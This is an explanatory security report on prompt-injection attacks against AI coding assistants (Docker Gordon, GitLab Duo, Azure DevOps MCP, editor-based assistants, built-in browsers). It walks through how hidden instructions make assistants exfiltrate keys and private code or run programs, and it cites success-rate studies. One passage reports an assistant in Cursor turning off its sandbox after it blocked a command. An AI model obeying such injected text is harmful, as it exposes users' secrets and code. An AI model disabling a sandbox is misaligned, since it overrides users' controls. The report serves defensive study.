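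According to Docker's pages about Gordon, administrators can disable specific tools for all users, lock the tool configuration and set boundaries on the working directory. But as of May 2026, the settings reference listed only a switch for Gordon as a whole, with no options for its tools or directories. Docker may have added those options since, or may offer them elsewhere. By default, the working directory doesn't restrict what Gordon can read, so a company that wants to keep Gordon inside project folders should confirm that the control exists before relying on it.

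### What leaves the machine

Docker encrypts the data that Gordon sends to its servers. What happens afterwards depends on the subscription:

| Subscription | What Docker keeps |
|---|---|
| Paid Docker Desktop plan (Pro, Team, Business) or paid Gordon plan (Plus, Max, Ultra) | No inputs or outputs |
| Personal (free) | Anonymised conversation threads for five days, to maintain service quality and fight abuse |

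Docker promises all users that it will not train AI models on the data. Its outside AI providers work under zero-data-retention agreements, under which they process prompts and answers without storing them. The launch post's blanket statement that Docker doesn't store users' code is hard to reconcile with the free tier, where a stored conversation could easily contain code. The cheapest paid Gordon plan, at $20 a month, removes the five-day storage.

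These terms govern Docker and its providers. They do nothing about data that an attacker has persuaded Gordon to send elsewhere.

Docker also tries to remove secrets from requests with portcullis, an open-source library that recognises around 240 patterns. According to Docker's *portcullis* (2026), the library scans the text once for keywords associated with secrets. If it finds one, it applies the corresponding rule, a regular expression for the secret's exact form, and replaces any match with `[REDACTED]`. The rules cover cloud keys, tokens from GitHub and many other services, private keys, and passwords in database addresses. They are based on the secret scanner in Docker's MCP gateway.

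Suppose Gordon reads a `.env` file to find out why a program can't connect to its database, and the file holds three secrets. The first is a GitHub token, `ghp_` followed by a long string of letters and digits. Both parts match the rule for GitHub tokens, so portcullis replaces the whole token. The second is a password inside a Postgres database address. Portcullis replaces only the password, so the provider still receives the user name, server and database name. The third is a password that an employee made up from three ordinary words for the company's own reporting tool. It has no prefix or standard form. Judging from the list of patterns, which mostly covers named products and standard formats, it would probably reach the provider unchanged.

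Redaction protects secrets that pass through the model. If Gordon reads the GitHub token and then follows an injected instruction to put the token into a web address, the address will contain only `[REDACTED]`.

A shell command can leak a secret that was never in the model's input. The model can propose a command that includes a file's known or guessed path and a destination. When the command runs, an ordinary program reads the file and sends its contents over the network. The contents never enter the conversation, so portcullis has nothing to redact.

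Docker Desktop's own logs were another source of secrets until 26 October 2026, when Docker fixed CVE-2026-114409 in version 4.97.0. The flaw had let Docker Desktop write other companies' API keys and access tokens in plain text to local logs and diagnostics bundles. The update cleans up existing logs, and Docker asks users to delete or sanitise any bundles they made earlier. The flaw wasn't in Gordon, but Gordon can read files, including logs, without approval, so the logs would have been a convenient target for a researcher who wanted to demonstrate a theft.

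### The 2025 attacks against today's settings

This assessment of how the 2025 attacks would fare today is based on Docker's documentation, not on a test. It assumes that Gordon retrieves the Docker Hub description with its web tool and that the model follows the injected instructions, which a newer model might refuse to do. In Pillar's attack, the description directed Gordon to the attacker's page, which contained instructions to collect private data and send it back in a web address. An attacker today would probably target files instead of build logs, because reading a file never triggers an approval prompt by default.

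| Step | Default, user approves each call | Default, user approved the web tool for the session at the first step | Auto-approve mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon retrieves the description | Prompt | Prompt | No prompt |
| Gordon fetches the attacker's page | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Gordon reads private files | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Gordon sends the data in a web address | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt |

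A user who approves each call separately has two good chances to stop the theft. The request for the attacker's page would show an unfamiliar address, and the last request would show an address filled with data.

The middle column is more worrying. The user asked Gordon to describe a repository, so a request to fetch its description looks reasonable, and approving it for the session saves a few clicks. The attack then finishes without another prompt. Redaction would remove secrets in familiar formats, but the attacker could still get source code, the chat history and any password that portcullis doesn't detect. This version of the attack could reach more than Pillar's did, because in 2025 Docker Desktop asked the user to choose a directory when a question required one.

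Noma's attack put instructions in an image label. If each shell command needed separate approval, the user would see the injected command before it ran. But if the user had already approved the shell for the session, perhaps to let Gordon inspect the image, the command would run at once. Noma found in 2025 that Gordon had only read access in Docker Desktop, which limited the damage there to data theft. Gordon now has shell access there too, so the same label could lead to deleted volumes or a stolen key file.

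In auto-approve mode, Gordon would not prompt the user for approval at any step of either attack. Disabled tools would stay disabled, deny rules would still apply, and redaction would still apply to text that passes through the model. Otherwise the user would depend on the model's resistance to prompt injection, as users did before November 2025, and Gordon can now reach more on the machine.

Docker's *YOLO Mode* (September 2026) lists prompt injection, exposed credentials and data theft among the risks of letting any agent run without approval prompts on a developer's own machine. It adds that these prompts don't fully solve the problem, because tired users approve the wrong request. Docker recommends running agents in a disposable environment without real credentials, and sells one called Docker Sandboxes.

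The advice is sound, but it suits a coding agent better than it suits Gordon. A coding agent can work on a copy of the project. Docker promotes Gordon as already having access to the developer's real containers, logs and images, and isolation would remove most of that access.

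## GitLab Duo: private source code leaked through a hidden comment

GitLab is a website where teams store code, discuss changes and track faults. Its assistant, Duo, uses Anthropic's Claude and runs on the site instead of the developer's machine. *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (Mayraz, 2025), a report for the security firm Legit Security, showed that a stranger could hide text in a public project and make Duo leak code from a private one. The victim only had to ask Duo a question. GitLab blocked the route through which the code leaked, but accounts differ on whether it did anything to stop Duo from obeying hidden text. In July 2026, another security firm reported a similar weakness in Microsoft's software for connecting assistants to Azure DevOps.

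### Duo answered with the asker's rights

Duo could read whatever the person using it could read, including private projects. This is usually sensible, since it stops Duo from showing people files they couldn't open themselves. But it leaves Duo open to the confused deputy problem, because Duo may use that person's access to follow instructions written by a stranger.

On GitLab, a developer proposes a code change by opening a merge request, and other people discuss it in comments. To answer a question about a merge request, Duo read the whole page, including the description, comments and code. In a public project, a stranger with a GitLab account could write some of that text.

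Mayraz planted instructions in the descriptions and comments of merge requests and issues, in source code, and in commit messages (the notes developers attach to saved changes). Duo responded to the instructions in all of these places, but the report doesn't give a success rate.

An attacker also has to keep people from noticing the instructions. GitLab's pages display formatted text, but the model received the raw text, and Mayraz used that difference in several ways. KaTeX, a tool for displaying mathematical formulas, can colour text white so that it disappears against a white page. Some Unicode characters are invisible but still reach the model. Mayraz also wrote instructions in Base16, which turns text into digits and letters that a person can see but is unlikely to read. The model could decode these instructions.

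### From a public file to a private merge request

In the main demonstration, Mayraz hid instructions in the source code of a merge request in a public project. A simulated victim then asked Duo a standard question about an HTML file there. When Duo read the file, the hidden instructions entered the model's context along with the code.

The instructions named a merge request in a private project and told Duo to look it up. GitLab's documentation said users could ask about a merge request without having it open, so this was a normal request for Duo. According to Willison, the model called the `merge_request_reader` tool. The victim was allowed to read the private merge request, so the tool returned its code changes.

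Next, the model encoded the changes in base64, which represents any data using characters that are mostly allowed in web addresses. It added the result to an address on a server the attacker controlled, then put that address in its answer inside an image tag, the HTML that tells a browser where to find a picture.

The attacker has to name the private merge request, which makes the attack harder. GitLab's addresses follow a fixed pattern of owner, project and number. The number is easy to guess, but outsiders often don't know what a company calls its private projects. Mayraz knew the name because the private project was his own. A real attacker might learn it from a former employee or a stray link. Mayraz also took only the changes from one merge request, far less than a whole project, though a merge request can easily contain unreleased code.

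### Why the victim didn't have to click

Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the data out, as with images in Gordon's answers. The victim's browser requested the address in the image tag, and Mayraz decoded the private code from that request.

GitLab had some protection against hostile HTML. Duo wrote its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and the chat window converted them to HTML. Mayraz noticed the style of a word changing while an answer was still arriving, which suggested that the window was converting each part before it had the rest. This can cause errors. For example, an image tag inside a code sample should appear as text, but the window can treat it as HTML if the characters that mark the sample haven't arrived yet. After some experimenting, Mayraz found wording that reliably made the window treat a tag as real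 HTML.

The answer also passed through DOMPurify, a widely used library that removes dangerous HTML. It mainly removes scripts, because an attacker's script could act on the site as the logged-in victim. By default it allows images, links and forms, since ordinary pages need them. Willison describes the streaming fault as a way past the filter against scripts, but Mayraz doesn't report running a script, and the theft didn't need one. In an ordinary web attack, a script might have to find the private data and prepare it for sending. Here the model had already done both, so an image was enough to send the data.

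### False advice and confidential issues

Mayraz also used hidden text to change what Duo told people. In one test, Duo recommended code that included a malicious JavaScript package. In others, it described a malicious merge request as harmless, or presented as safe a link that could lead the user to a fake login page. These attacks require the victim to copy the code, follow the link or accept the change, but people ask an assistant to review code partly because they don't want to check every line themselves.

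The most alarming claim is that Duo could leak confidential issues, which teams use to discuss security flaws they haven't fixed yet. Duo could read any confidential issue that the user could open, and Mayraz describes how hidden text might lead it to send out the details of such a flaw by the same image route. Mayraz presents this as a scenario, while the main demonstration was the theft of source code. OECD's *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists this leak among the things researchers did. That seems to overstate what they showed, although the scenario is plausible because Duo could read issues as well as code.

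### What GitLab fixed, and what it may not have

Legit Security reported its findings on 12 February 2025 and published them on 22 May, after GitLab had released a patch. The patch stops Duo's chat window from displaying tags such as images and forms if they point to sites outside gitlab.com. Docker closed a similar route in Gordon that November.

Accounts conflict on how GitLab responded to the prompt injection. According to Mayraz, GitLab acknowledged it as a security issue and confirmed that it had fixed both the prompt injection and the HTML fault, though the only patch Mayraz describes concerns HTML. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reports that GitLab told Legit Security the remaining prompt injection was not a security issue, because it did not directly lead to unauthorised access or code execution. CSO Online quotes the researchers as crediting GitLab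 with patching the HTML injection and does not mention a second fix. GitLab may have changed its position after the first articles appeared, but that is a guess.

Techzine also argues that the flaw had little to do with AI, which is partly right. Web developers have had to guard against HTML from strangers for decades, and they could treat a model's answer with the same suspicion as a forum comment. GitLab's fix was ordinary code, and it stopped the demonstrated theft even if Duo still followed the hidden instructions.

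The HTML fault exposed the private code only because Duo also followed the attacker's instructions while using the victim's permissions. The attacker couldn't open the private merge request, and an image tag can only send data already in its URL, so the attacker needed Duo to put the code there. Preventing either fault would have stopped this theft, and GitLab could prevent the HTML fault much more reliably.

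The patch leaves several other attacks largely untouched:

| Effect of hidden text | What has to happen next | Does the display fix stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private code placed in an image address | The browser loads the image | Yes, for outside sites |
| Link to a fake login page | The user clicks | Probably, since Willison says the check covers links too |
| Malicious package in suggested code | The user runs the code | No |
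| Malicious merge request described as safe | A reviewer accepts it | No |
| Private text included in a public review | Duo posts the review | No |

The last row comes from *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025), a report that GitLab received ten days after Mayraz published. The test used Duo's review feature, which posts a review on a merge request when a user mentions Duo in a comment. It ran in a public project with GitLab's experimental AI features switched on. In the merge request, a team member had linked to a confidential issue. Outsiders could see the link but couldn't open the issue or read its title.

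The attacker then added a comment that looked like a short greeting. It also contained an instruction, hidden in link notation that GitLab doesn't display in full, for Duo to include the titles of any linked issues in its review. When the team member requested a review, Duo looked up the confidential issue with that person's permissions and put its title in a public comment. In repeated tests without the hidden text, Duo at most repeated the link.

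A title is a small leak, and rogerace rated the loss of confidentiality as low, but a title can still reveal that a product has a particular unfixed flaw. Duo posts the private text on GitLab itself, where the attacker can read it, so the attack needs no image or outside server, and checking that images point to gitlab.com does not prevent it.

This case also weakens the argument that Techzine attributes to GitLab. Hidden text led Duo to reveal something to a person who had no right to see it, which is hard to distinguish from unauthorised access. GitLab had earlier closed a separate report from rogerace about the invisible text as informative. That was reasonable when the trick could only hide part of someone's own comment, but the trick became useful to attackers once an assistant was also reading the comments.

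### The same structure in Azure DevOps

Microsoft offers an MCP server that lets assistants use Azure DevOps, its service for storing code, planning work and running automated builds. *Azure DevOps MCP Server, Public Preview* lists pull requests (Microsoft's name for merge requests), work items, test plans, builds, releases and wiki pages among the things an assistant can reach. The original version runs locally and signs in with a personal access token, a credential that carries the user's permissions.

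In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security reported that a contributor could use a pull request to take over a reviewer's assistant. In Manifold's test, described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026), the contributor put instructions for the assistant in an HTML comment in the pull request's description. Browsers don't display such comments, so the reviewer saw an ordinary description, but the Azure DevOps MCP server passed the full text to the model.

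When the reviewer asked the assistant to review the change, the attack ran in this order:

1. The assistant fetched the pull request, and the hidden comment entered the model's context.
2. The model started a pipeline, an automated build or test run, in a different project.
3. It read a confidential wiki page that the contributor couldn't open.
4. It posted the page's contents as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor could read them.

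The reviewer's permissions covered all of these calls. Manifold says the same access could reach source code, secrets and work items, but its test took only the wiki page. Manifold considers it normal for a reviewer to have more access than the author of a change, because the reviewer is often more senior.

As in rogerace's test, the private text never had to leave the code host. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves Azure DevOps MCP Server from Preview to General Availability* (2025) describes the local server as a way for assistants to work with a company's data without exposing it externally. Even if the data stays internal, this doesn't protect it from a colleague or contractor who can read the result.

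### A safeguard on some tools but not others

Microsoft had already added spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text as data, to the Azure DevOps server. Microsoft (2025), in guidance published that April, describes doing this with delimiters and special markers. The tools that return wiki pages and build logs passed their output through a shared function that added such delimiters. The tool that returns a pull request did not, so the model received the contributor's description unmarked.

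The Hacker News checked the server's source code on 21 July and found that the gap was still there. Adding the markers would be a small change, but it isn't clear how much they would help, because the published account doesn't compare Manifold's attack with and without them.

The server could also remove HTML comments before passing a description to the model. That would have stopped this version of the attack more dependably, because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. An attacker could still look for another way to hide the text, as Mayraz did on GitLab, or write the instructions in plain view and hope the reviewer skims.

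Manifold got the same result with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, so the problem isn't specific to one model or harness. But both ran in auto-approve mode. With approval prompts on, the reviewer could have noticed the assistant trying to start a build in another project, which it had no obvious reason to do during a code review.

### Microsoft's response

Microsoft thanked Manifold and called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk", but did not tell The Hacker News whether it would change the code or assign a CVE. It pointed out that the attacker needs write access to a project and that a second person has to use an AI tool on the text. The need for write access limits who can attack, since the Azure attacker must already be a contributor or get hold of a contributor's account, whereas on GitLab a stranger could comment on a public project.

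Microsoft's advice to "review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them" is less convincing. The reviewer in Manifold's test could have read the description carefully and still missed the instructions, because the page didn't show them.

As of 21 July, the flaw had no fixed release and no CVE in public databases, and nobody had reported an attack outside Manifold's own tests. Aviatrix, another security vendor, calls the flaw critical by its own rating. An attack requires write access and auto-approve mode, which suggests a lower rating, at least for teams that keep approval prompts on.

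Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) announced the full release of a Microsoft-hosted version and recommended it over the local one. Manifold had tested only the local server, but it blamed the code that handles the text, not how the assistant connects. If that is right, the hosted server could have the same gap. In the announcement, Microsoft said it had aligned the two servers' tools, but it did not mention prompt injection or the pull-request tool.

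Manifold also warns about reviews that start automatically. In its test, a person requested the review and might have noticed something odd in the result. If every new pull request starts a review, the hidden text takes effect without anyone requesting one. Build workflows triggered by public issues have the same problem. Microsoft is adding automatic reviews to Azure DevOps through a separate product, which Hellem (2026) announced in August in *Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos (public preview)*. Manifold didn't test it, and the product's permissions may well be narrower.

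Teams that use the MCP server can reduce the risk without waiting for Microsoft. The Hacker News recommends a token that covers only the project under review, and a smaller set of tools. A code review doesn't need to start builds or read wiki pages. Removing the tool that posts comments would also have stopped the data from leaving in Manifold's test, but the reviewer would then have to paste the assistant's findings into the pull request by hand. To look for past attacks, a team can search open pull requests for hidden HTML comments and check the assistant's logs for builds started or wiki pages read in other projects.

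## Assistants inside code editors: ordinary editor features that leak files or run programs

GitLab's chat window loaded images automatically, so an image in one of Duo's answers could send private code to a stranger. Code editors do far more automatically, and they run on the developer's own machine. In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a six-month study of assistants in code editors. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is an editor with tools for building and testing programs.) He reported over 30 flaws, 24 of them with CVE identifiers, in products including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. In the two main kinds of attack described below, the assistant only reads and writes files, and the editor then leaks the data or runs the attacker's program.

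### Features designed for a person at the keyboard

An editor checks files for mistakes while the developer types. It also starts helper programs such as Git, which records the project's history, and reads many of its settings from files inside the project. These features were reasonably safe as long as a person controlled the files, because anyone who could change them was usually the developer or an intruder who had already taken over the machine. The main exception was projects downloaded from strangers, so editors ask whether the developer trusts such a project before applying its riskier settings.

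An assistant weakens that protection because a stranger's text can lead it to change files in a project the developer already trusts. The developer may have written the whole project, and the instruction may arrive months later in a web page or a bug report. Even a file name can contain the instruction. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the Windsurf editor, which copied file names into the model's context along with any instructions they contained.

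Marzouk, who has spent a decade in offensive security according to Resilient Cyber's *Exploiting AI IDEs*, argues that vendors overlooked the editor when they considered possible attacks. He told The Hacker News that vendors treat its features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years". His attacks combine an indirect prompt injection, a tool call that runs without an approval prompt, and an existing editor feature that causes the harm.

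Earlier attacks on coding assistants mostly abused the assistant's own tools or changed its configuration. The last step of Marzouk's attacks happens in the editor, so one technique can work against several products that share an editor. For example, Copilot runs inside Microsoft's VS Code, and Cursor is built on it. The attacks also don't need a compromised extension or plugin.

### A data file that makes the editor contact a stranger

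JSON is a common text format for data and configuration. A schema is a second file that describes what a JSON file may contain, such as which fields are allowed and whether a value must be a number. Editors use schemas to underline mistakes and suggest field names. A JSON file can give the web address of its schema, and many editors download the schema from there without asking.

That download is the outward channel in CVE-2025-49150, a flaw in Cursor. Suppose a developer asks the assistant to follow an online tutorial, and the tutorial's author has planted instructions in it:

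1. The model reads a file that contains a private key, using its ordinary file-reading tool.
2. It writes a new JSON file into the project. The file gives a schema address on the attacker's server, with the key included in the address.
3. The editor tries to download the schema, and the key appears in the server's log.

The attacker's server doesn't have to return a schema, because the request has already delivered the key.

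The assistant makes two tool calls here, a file read and a file write, and neither uses the network. An approval prompt for web requests would therefore never appear, and a list of approved domains attached to the assistant's fetch tool would have no effect. A developer who applied Willison's test for data theft only to the assistant's tools could have concluded that the assistant had no way to send data out.

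According to the public CVE entry, Cursor downloaded schemas by default before version 0.51.0, which fixed the flaw. With the downloads switched off, developers lose some automatic checking, but this blocks the attack even if the model follows all of the attacker's instructions. The same technique worked in five other products. Two of them, Roo Code and JetBrains' Junie, have CVEs for it, while GitHub Copilot and Kiro do not. Anthropic addressed it in Claude Code with a security warning that leaves the decision to the user.

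### A settings file that names a program

The second kind of attack runs a program instead of leaking a file. Editors rely on outside programs for some jobs. For example, VS Code checks PHP code by running the PHP program installed on the machine, and a setting specifies that program's location. A project can include its own settings in `.vscode/settings.json`.

In Marzouk's attack, the injected text leads the model to put the attacker's code in an executable file and then point the setting to that file. The next time the editor checks PHP code, it runs the attacker's program with the developer's privileges. A similar Git setting gives the same result in other editors. The attack affected GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), Cursor, Roo Code, Zed and Claude Code.

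The assistant only edits files, so the developer has no command to approve, and The Hacker News notes that the affected products approve edits inside the open project by default. A developer can review and undo an edit afterwards. But if the file controls which programs the editor runs, the edit can take effect at once, as a command does, and undoing it doesn't reverse what the program did.

Microsoft patched CVE-2025-53773 in August 2025. Anthropic again chose a warning for Claude Code.

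The same settings file can also hold the assistant's own options, such as auto-approve mode, so an injected instruction could have Copilot switch off its approval prompts and then run any command. The sources disagree about the identifiers. Liu and colleagues list this version of the attack as CVE-2025-62222, while Marzouk lists CVE-2025-53773 for Copilot's settings file and describes the version that names a program. A team checking whether its copy of Copilot is safe should look for both fixes.

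Protecting one settings file isn't enough either, because Marzouk found another route through workspace files, which describe a project made up of several folders and can override the settings of each. A vendor that wants to require approval for dangerous edits has to find every file that can start a program, including files that belong to extensions, and keep the list current as the editor changes. It also has to check which file an edit will actually change. In July 2026 the security firm Wiz showed that a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, could lead six assistants to change files outside the project, as The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports.

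### What Marzouk's advice would prevent

Marzouk advises developers to use assistants only with projects and MCP servers they trust, and to look for hidden instructions in any web page they give the assistant. Fewer attacks would then reach the model, but even a trusted MCP server can pass on an attacker's text, as the Azure DevOps server did.

His advice to vendors includes giving the assistant's tools as few privileges as possible and running its commands in a sandbox. A sandbox that covers only the assistant's shell commands wouldn't stop either attack, because the editor itself makes the schema request and starts the PHP checker outside the sandbox. Sandboxing the whole editor would be much more effective but less convenient, because developers expect their editor to have access to their files and tools.

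Marzouk's broader principle, which he calls "Secure for AI", is that designers should consider how an AI component could misuse each existing feature of a product. Reviewing every feature is a lot of work for an editor that has accumulated them over decades, but without that review, dangerous features seem likely to remain until researchers find them.

### What "100% of tested tools" establishes

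Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* reports that all the tested editors and assistants were vulnerable. The affected products it names are GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie, Cline, Gemini CLI and Claude Code.

This is good evidence that several companies made the same mistake. The list includes products from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and JetBrains as well as start-ups, and apparently none of the companies had fully considered what the editor would do with a file the model wrote.

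The figure is weaker evidence about how much danger any one developer is in. A product counts as vulnerable if Marzouk found one working attack against it, however often that attack fails. He chose the products, and several of them share a base editor, so they are not ten independent tests. For example, if VS Code downloads schemas automatically, every assistant that can write JSON files there has the same problem.

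Marzouk calls the attacks universal, but The Hacker News lists six affected products for the schema attack, five for the settings-file attack and three for the workspace-file attack. The article describes these as examples, so the full lists may be longer.

The percentage also doesn't measure real attacks, and The Hacker News doesn't report any that used these flaws. The percentage reflects products as they were in 2025, before many of the fixes. Each attack works only if the model follows the injected instructions. The probability that it does varies a great deal, and other researchers have tried to measure it.

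### AIShellJack: 314 attacks on Cursor and Copilot in 2025

The 84% success rate that Bouras and colleagues cite comes from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102 in mid-2025. The test system, AIShellJack, used 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

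Each instruction went into a coding rule file, which tells the assistant what conventions a project follows. Developers often download these files from public collections. AIShellJack opened a real open-source project with the poisoned rule file and asked the assistant to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does). It then recorded every command the assistant ran.

On a TypeScript project, the success rates were:

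| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's automatic choice of model | 83.4% | Not applicable |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

The paper also gives 73.9% for Gemini in Cursor, without explaining the difference. With Cursor's automatic choice of model, the rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects. The same model did noticeably better in Copilot than in Cursor, so the software around the model probably matters too.

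The test conditions favoured the attacker. Both editors ran in auto-approve mode with no restrictions on commands. The attacker's instructions were also in a file that the assistant is supposed to follow, which gives them much more influence than a comment on a web page would have. Each test ran only once.

A command could count as a successful attack if it shared only a small part of its text with the expected one. The researchers checked 339 of their 2,826 results by hand and found that the automatic classification was right 99.1% of the time. Of the attacks it counted as successful, 89.6% had carried out the whole malicious action, so requiring a complete attack would lower the success rates somewhat without changing the overall result.

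The mix of attacks is a bigger reason for caution, because many of the 314 instructions asked for something that does no damage on its own, such as listing the environment variables. Attacks that gathered information about the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time, while attacks that sent data out succeeded in 25 of 45 tests (55.6%). The second figure is more relevant to someone worried about stolen keys.

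Success depended heavily on the wording of the injected text. The standard version presented the attack as a mandatory first step needed for debugging. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, versions that kept the "mandatory" label succeeded 15 to 19 times, one with minimal explanation succeeded once, and one that mentioned only debugging never succeeded. The developer's own wording made little difference. The 84% is therefore the success rate of one effective template against assistants of that period. A vendor could probably have blocked that template without making its product much safer against other templates.

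Liu and colleagues also tested whether removing the assistant's access to the terminal would help. They changed the instructions to make the assistant put the malicious commands into the project's main Python file. In 277 of 314 tests, the assistant wrote code containing the malicious pattern. A developer who later ran the program normally would also run the attack. As with Marzouk's settings file, permission to write files was nearly equivalent to permission to run programs.

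### Measurements from 2026

Later studies tested newer products, with mixed results. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), published in August, put malicious instructions into code repositories and gave coding agents several routine jobs. When the job was to set up the project, the instructions were in a configuration file. For the other jobs, such as running the project's tests, they were in a test file. With plainly worded requests, attacks during setup and testing succeeded at these rates:

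| Agent and model | Setting up the project | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |

On another job, the rates were lower, from 2.6% to 17.5%. Each figure comes from about 40 runs, so small differences mean little. But the gap between Codex and OpenCode on the test-running job is too large to dismiss. Both used GPT-5.4, which again suggests that the software around the model affects the rates.

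The agents rarely warned the user while running tests. Codex with GPT-5.5 did so in 2.5% of runs, compared with 32.5% when setting up a project. Running a project's tests means running whatever the project's author wrote, so an odd instruction in a test file may look like part of the task.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, the researchers found that the developer's wording had some effect. During project setup, attacks on Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 40 runs (12.5%) after a terse request and in 13 of 40 (32.5%) after a vague one with typing errors. With so few runs, the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

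*CARI* (October 2026) reports higher success rates for injections that reach an agent while it is working. The attacks were developed against mini-swe-agent, a simple research agent, and then tried on commercial products. With GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate fell from 84.7% in mini-swe-agent to 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 98.0% in mini-swe-agent to 58.7% in Claude Code.

Those averages combine very different results for different attacks. Collecting the machine's IP address and erasing the record of the agent's actions worked every time in both products. Installing an untrusted package worked at least 93.3% of the time. Changing file permissions and adding a fake SSH key never worked, although most of the editors in the 2025 study would overwrite the file that holds such keys.

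The failed attacks on SSH keys also used the most obviously suspicious wording, so according to the study, this comparison can't show whether the products were resisting the action or just the wording. An attacker can change the wording, so the keys may still be at risk. The package result is more worrying because installing packages is a normal part of a coding agent's work, and a malicious package can do almost anything the developer can.

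Tests using real attacks gave more reassuring results. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) took 43 attacks that people had planted on GitHub and replayed them offline against five current models. Four models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never complied. The fifth, a small and fast model, gpt-5.6-luna, complied with eight. Most of the attacks targeted agents that sort incoming bug reports, so the results are weaker evidence about editors. Some of the resistance also made the models less useful, as Sonnet returned no answer in 16 of its 43 runs and Opus in 22.

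Newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in general, found that attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Attacks can also do harm when they fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the most resistant models tested, but it completed 52.6% of legitimate tasks when injected text was present, down from 75.0% without it.

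These rates are much higher than the 2.51% that Dziemian and colleagues measured in coding scenarios. Participants in their competition inserted attacks into conversations taken from real coding agents, and the organisers suggest that such conversations may resemble the examples companies use in safety training. Their figure also counts failed drafts, which lowers it. None of these percentages measures a developer's chance of being successfully attacked on a particular day. But they show that, on routine jobs in 2026, some widely used agents still followed malicious instructions often enough for an attacker to rely on.

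The studies suggest how often the injection, the first part of Marzouk's attacks, might work, though none measured those attacks directly. What happens after the injection depends on the editor.

### Browsers built into coding tools

Coding tools increasingly include a small web browser, so that a developer can preview a web page and the assistant can see the result. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes flaws in five of these browsers. The security firm Forever Security disclosed the flaws in autumn 2026 and groups them under the name EMBRACE. A more resistant model would not have helped much with some of them.

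An ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a page opened from the disk can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what appears in the address bar. According to Forever's researcher Gal Weizman, the vendors loosened their browsers for the assistant's benefit, and each of the five products broke one of these rules:

| Product | What a page could do | Status on 29 October 2026 |
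|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Have the assistant run a program, after the user pressed Enter | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | Read any file on the machine | Apparently fixed |
| Codex | Read any file on the machine | No fix |
| VS Code | Read any file on the machine | No fix |

(Help Net Security doesn't describe a fix for Claude Desktop, but it names only Codex and VS Code as still open.)

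The three file-reading flaws exposed the most. In Forever's demonstration, a developer asked the assistant to set up a project that looked like a financial report. The assistant offered a link to an HTML file in the project, and the developer clicked it. Without any visible sign, the page collected and sent out SSH keys, `.env` files and access tokens for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Codex didn't confine such a page to its project folder. Claude Desktop and VS Code did, but the limit didn't cover scripts that the page ran in the background.

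In this attack, the model only followed the developer's request and linked to a file in the project, so there was no harmful tool call for it to refuse or for the developer to reject at an approval prompt. The browser carried out the remaining steps, much as the editor fetched the schema in Marzouk's attack.

The Cursor flaw, by contrast, depended on misleading the model. A web page showed the developer a harmless-looking button, while hidden text told the assistant to run a command. The assistant asked for permission, which the developer could give by pressing Enter once. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the assistant turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page hadn't told it to. A sandbox that the assistant can turn off protects more against accidents than against attacks. In the test, the command only opened the Calculator app, and Forever says the attack doesn't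 work every time.

In GitHub Copilot, the false address let a fake sign-in form appear to come from GitHub. The assistant's list of open tabs also showed the false address, so asking the assistant to check the page wouldn't have exposed the trick. The flaw gave the page no access to the machine, so an attacker would still have needed the user to type in a password.

### Disagreement over the file-reading flaws

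Cursor never replied to Forever's report of 10 September but released a fix three weeks later. GitHub fixed the Copilot flaw before Forever reported it. Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever's reports of the file-reading flaws, on the grounds that the developer had already chosen to trust the project. Anthropic declined the report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one Noma Security filed a day later. OpenAI had not answered a report from 27 July by the time the article appeared.

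The vendors have a point, because setting up a project often means running its code, and that code could read the same SSH keys without any flaw in the browser. For a developer who would have run the setup script anyway, the HTML page adds little risk.

It adds more risk for a careful developer, who might read the scripts first and see no danger in opening a report. People reasonably expect that a web page can't search their disk, because ordinary browsers have prevented this for years. Weizman also argues that developers have little choice but to trust the project, since these tools are unusable otherwise and "everyone just hits 'Trust'".

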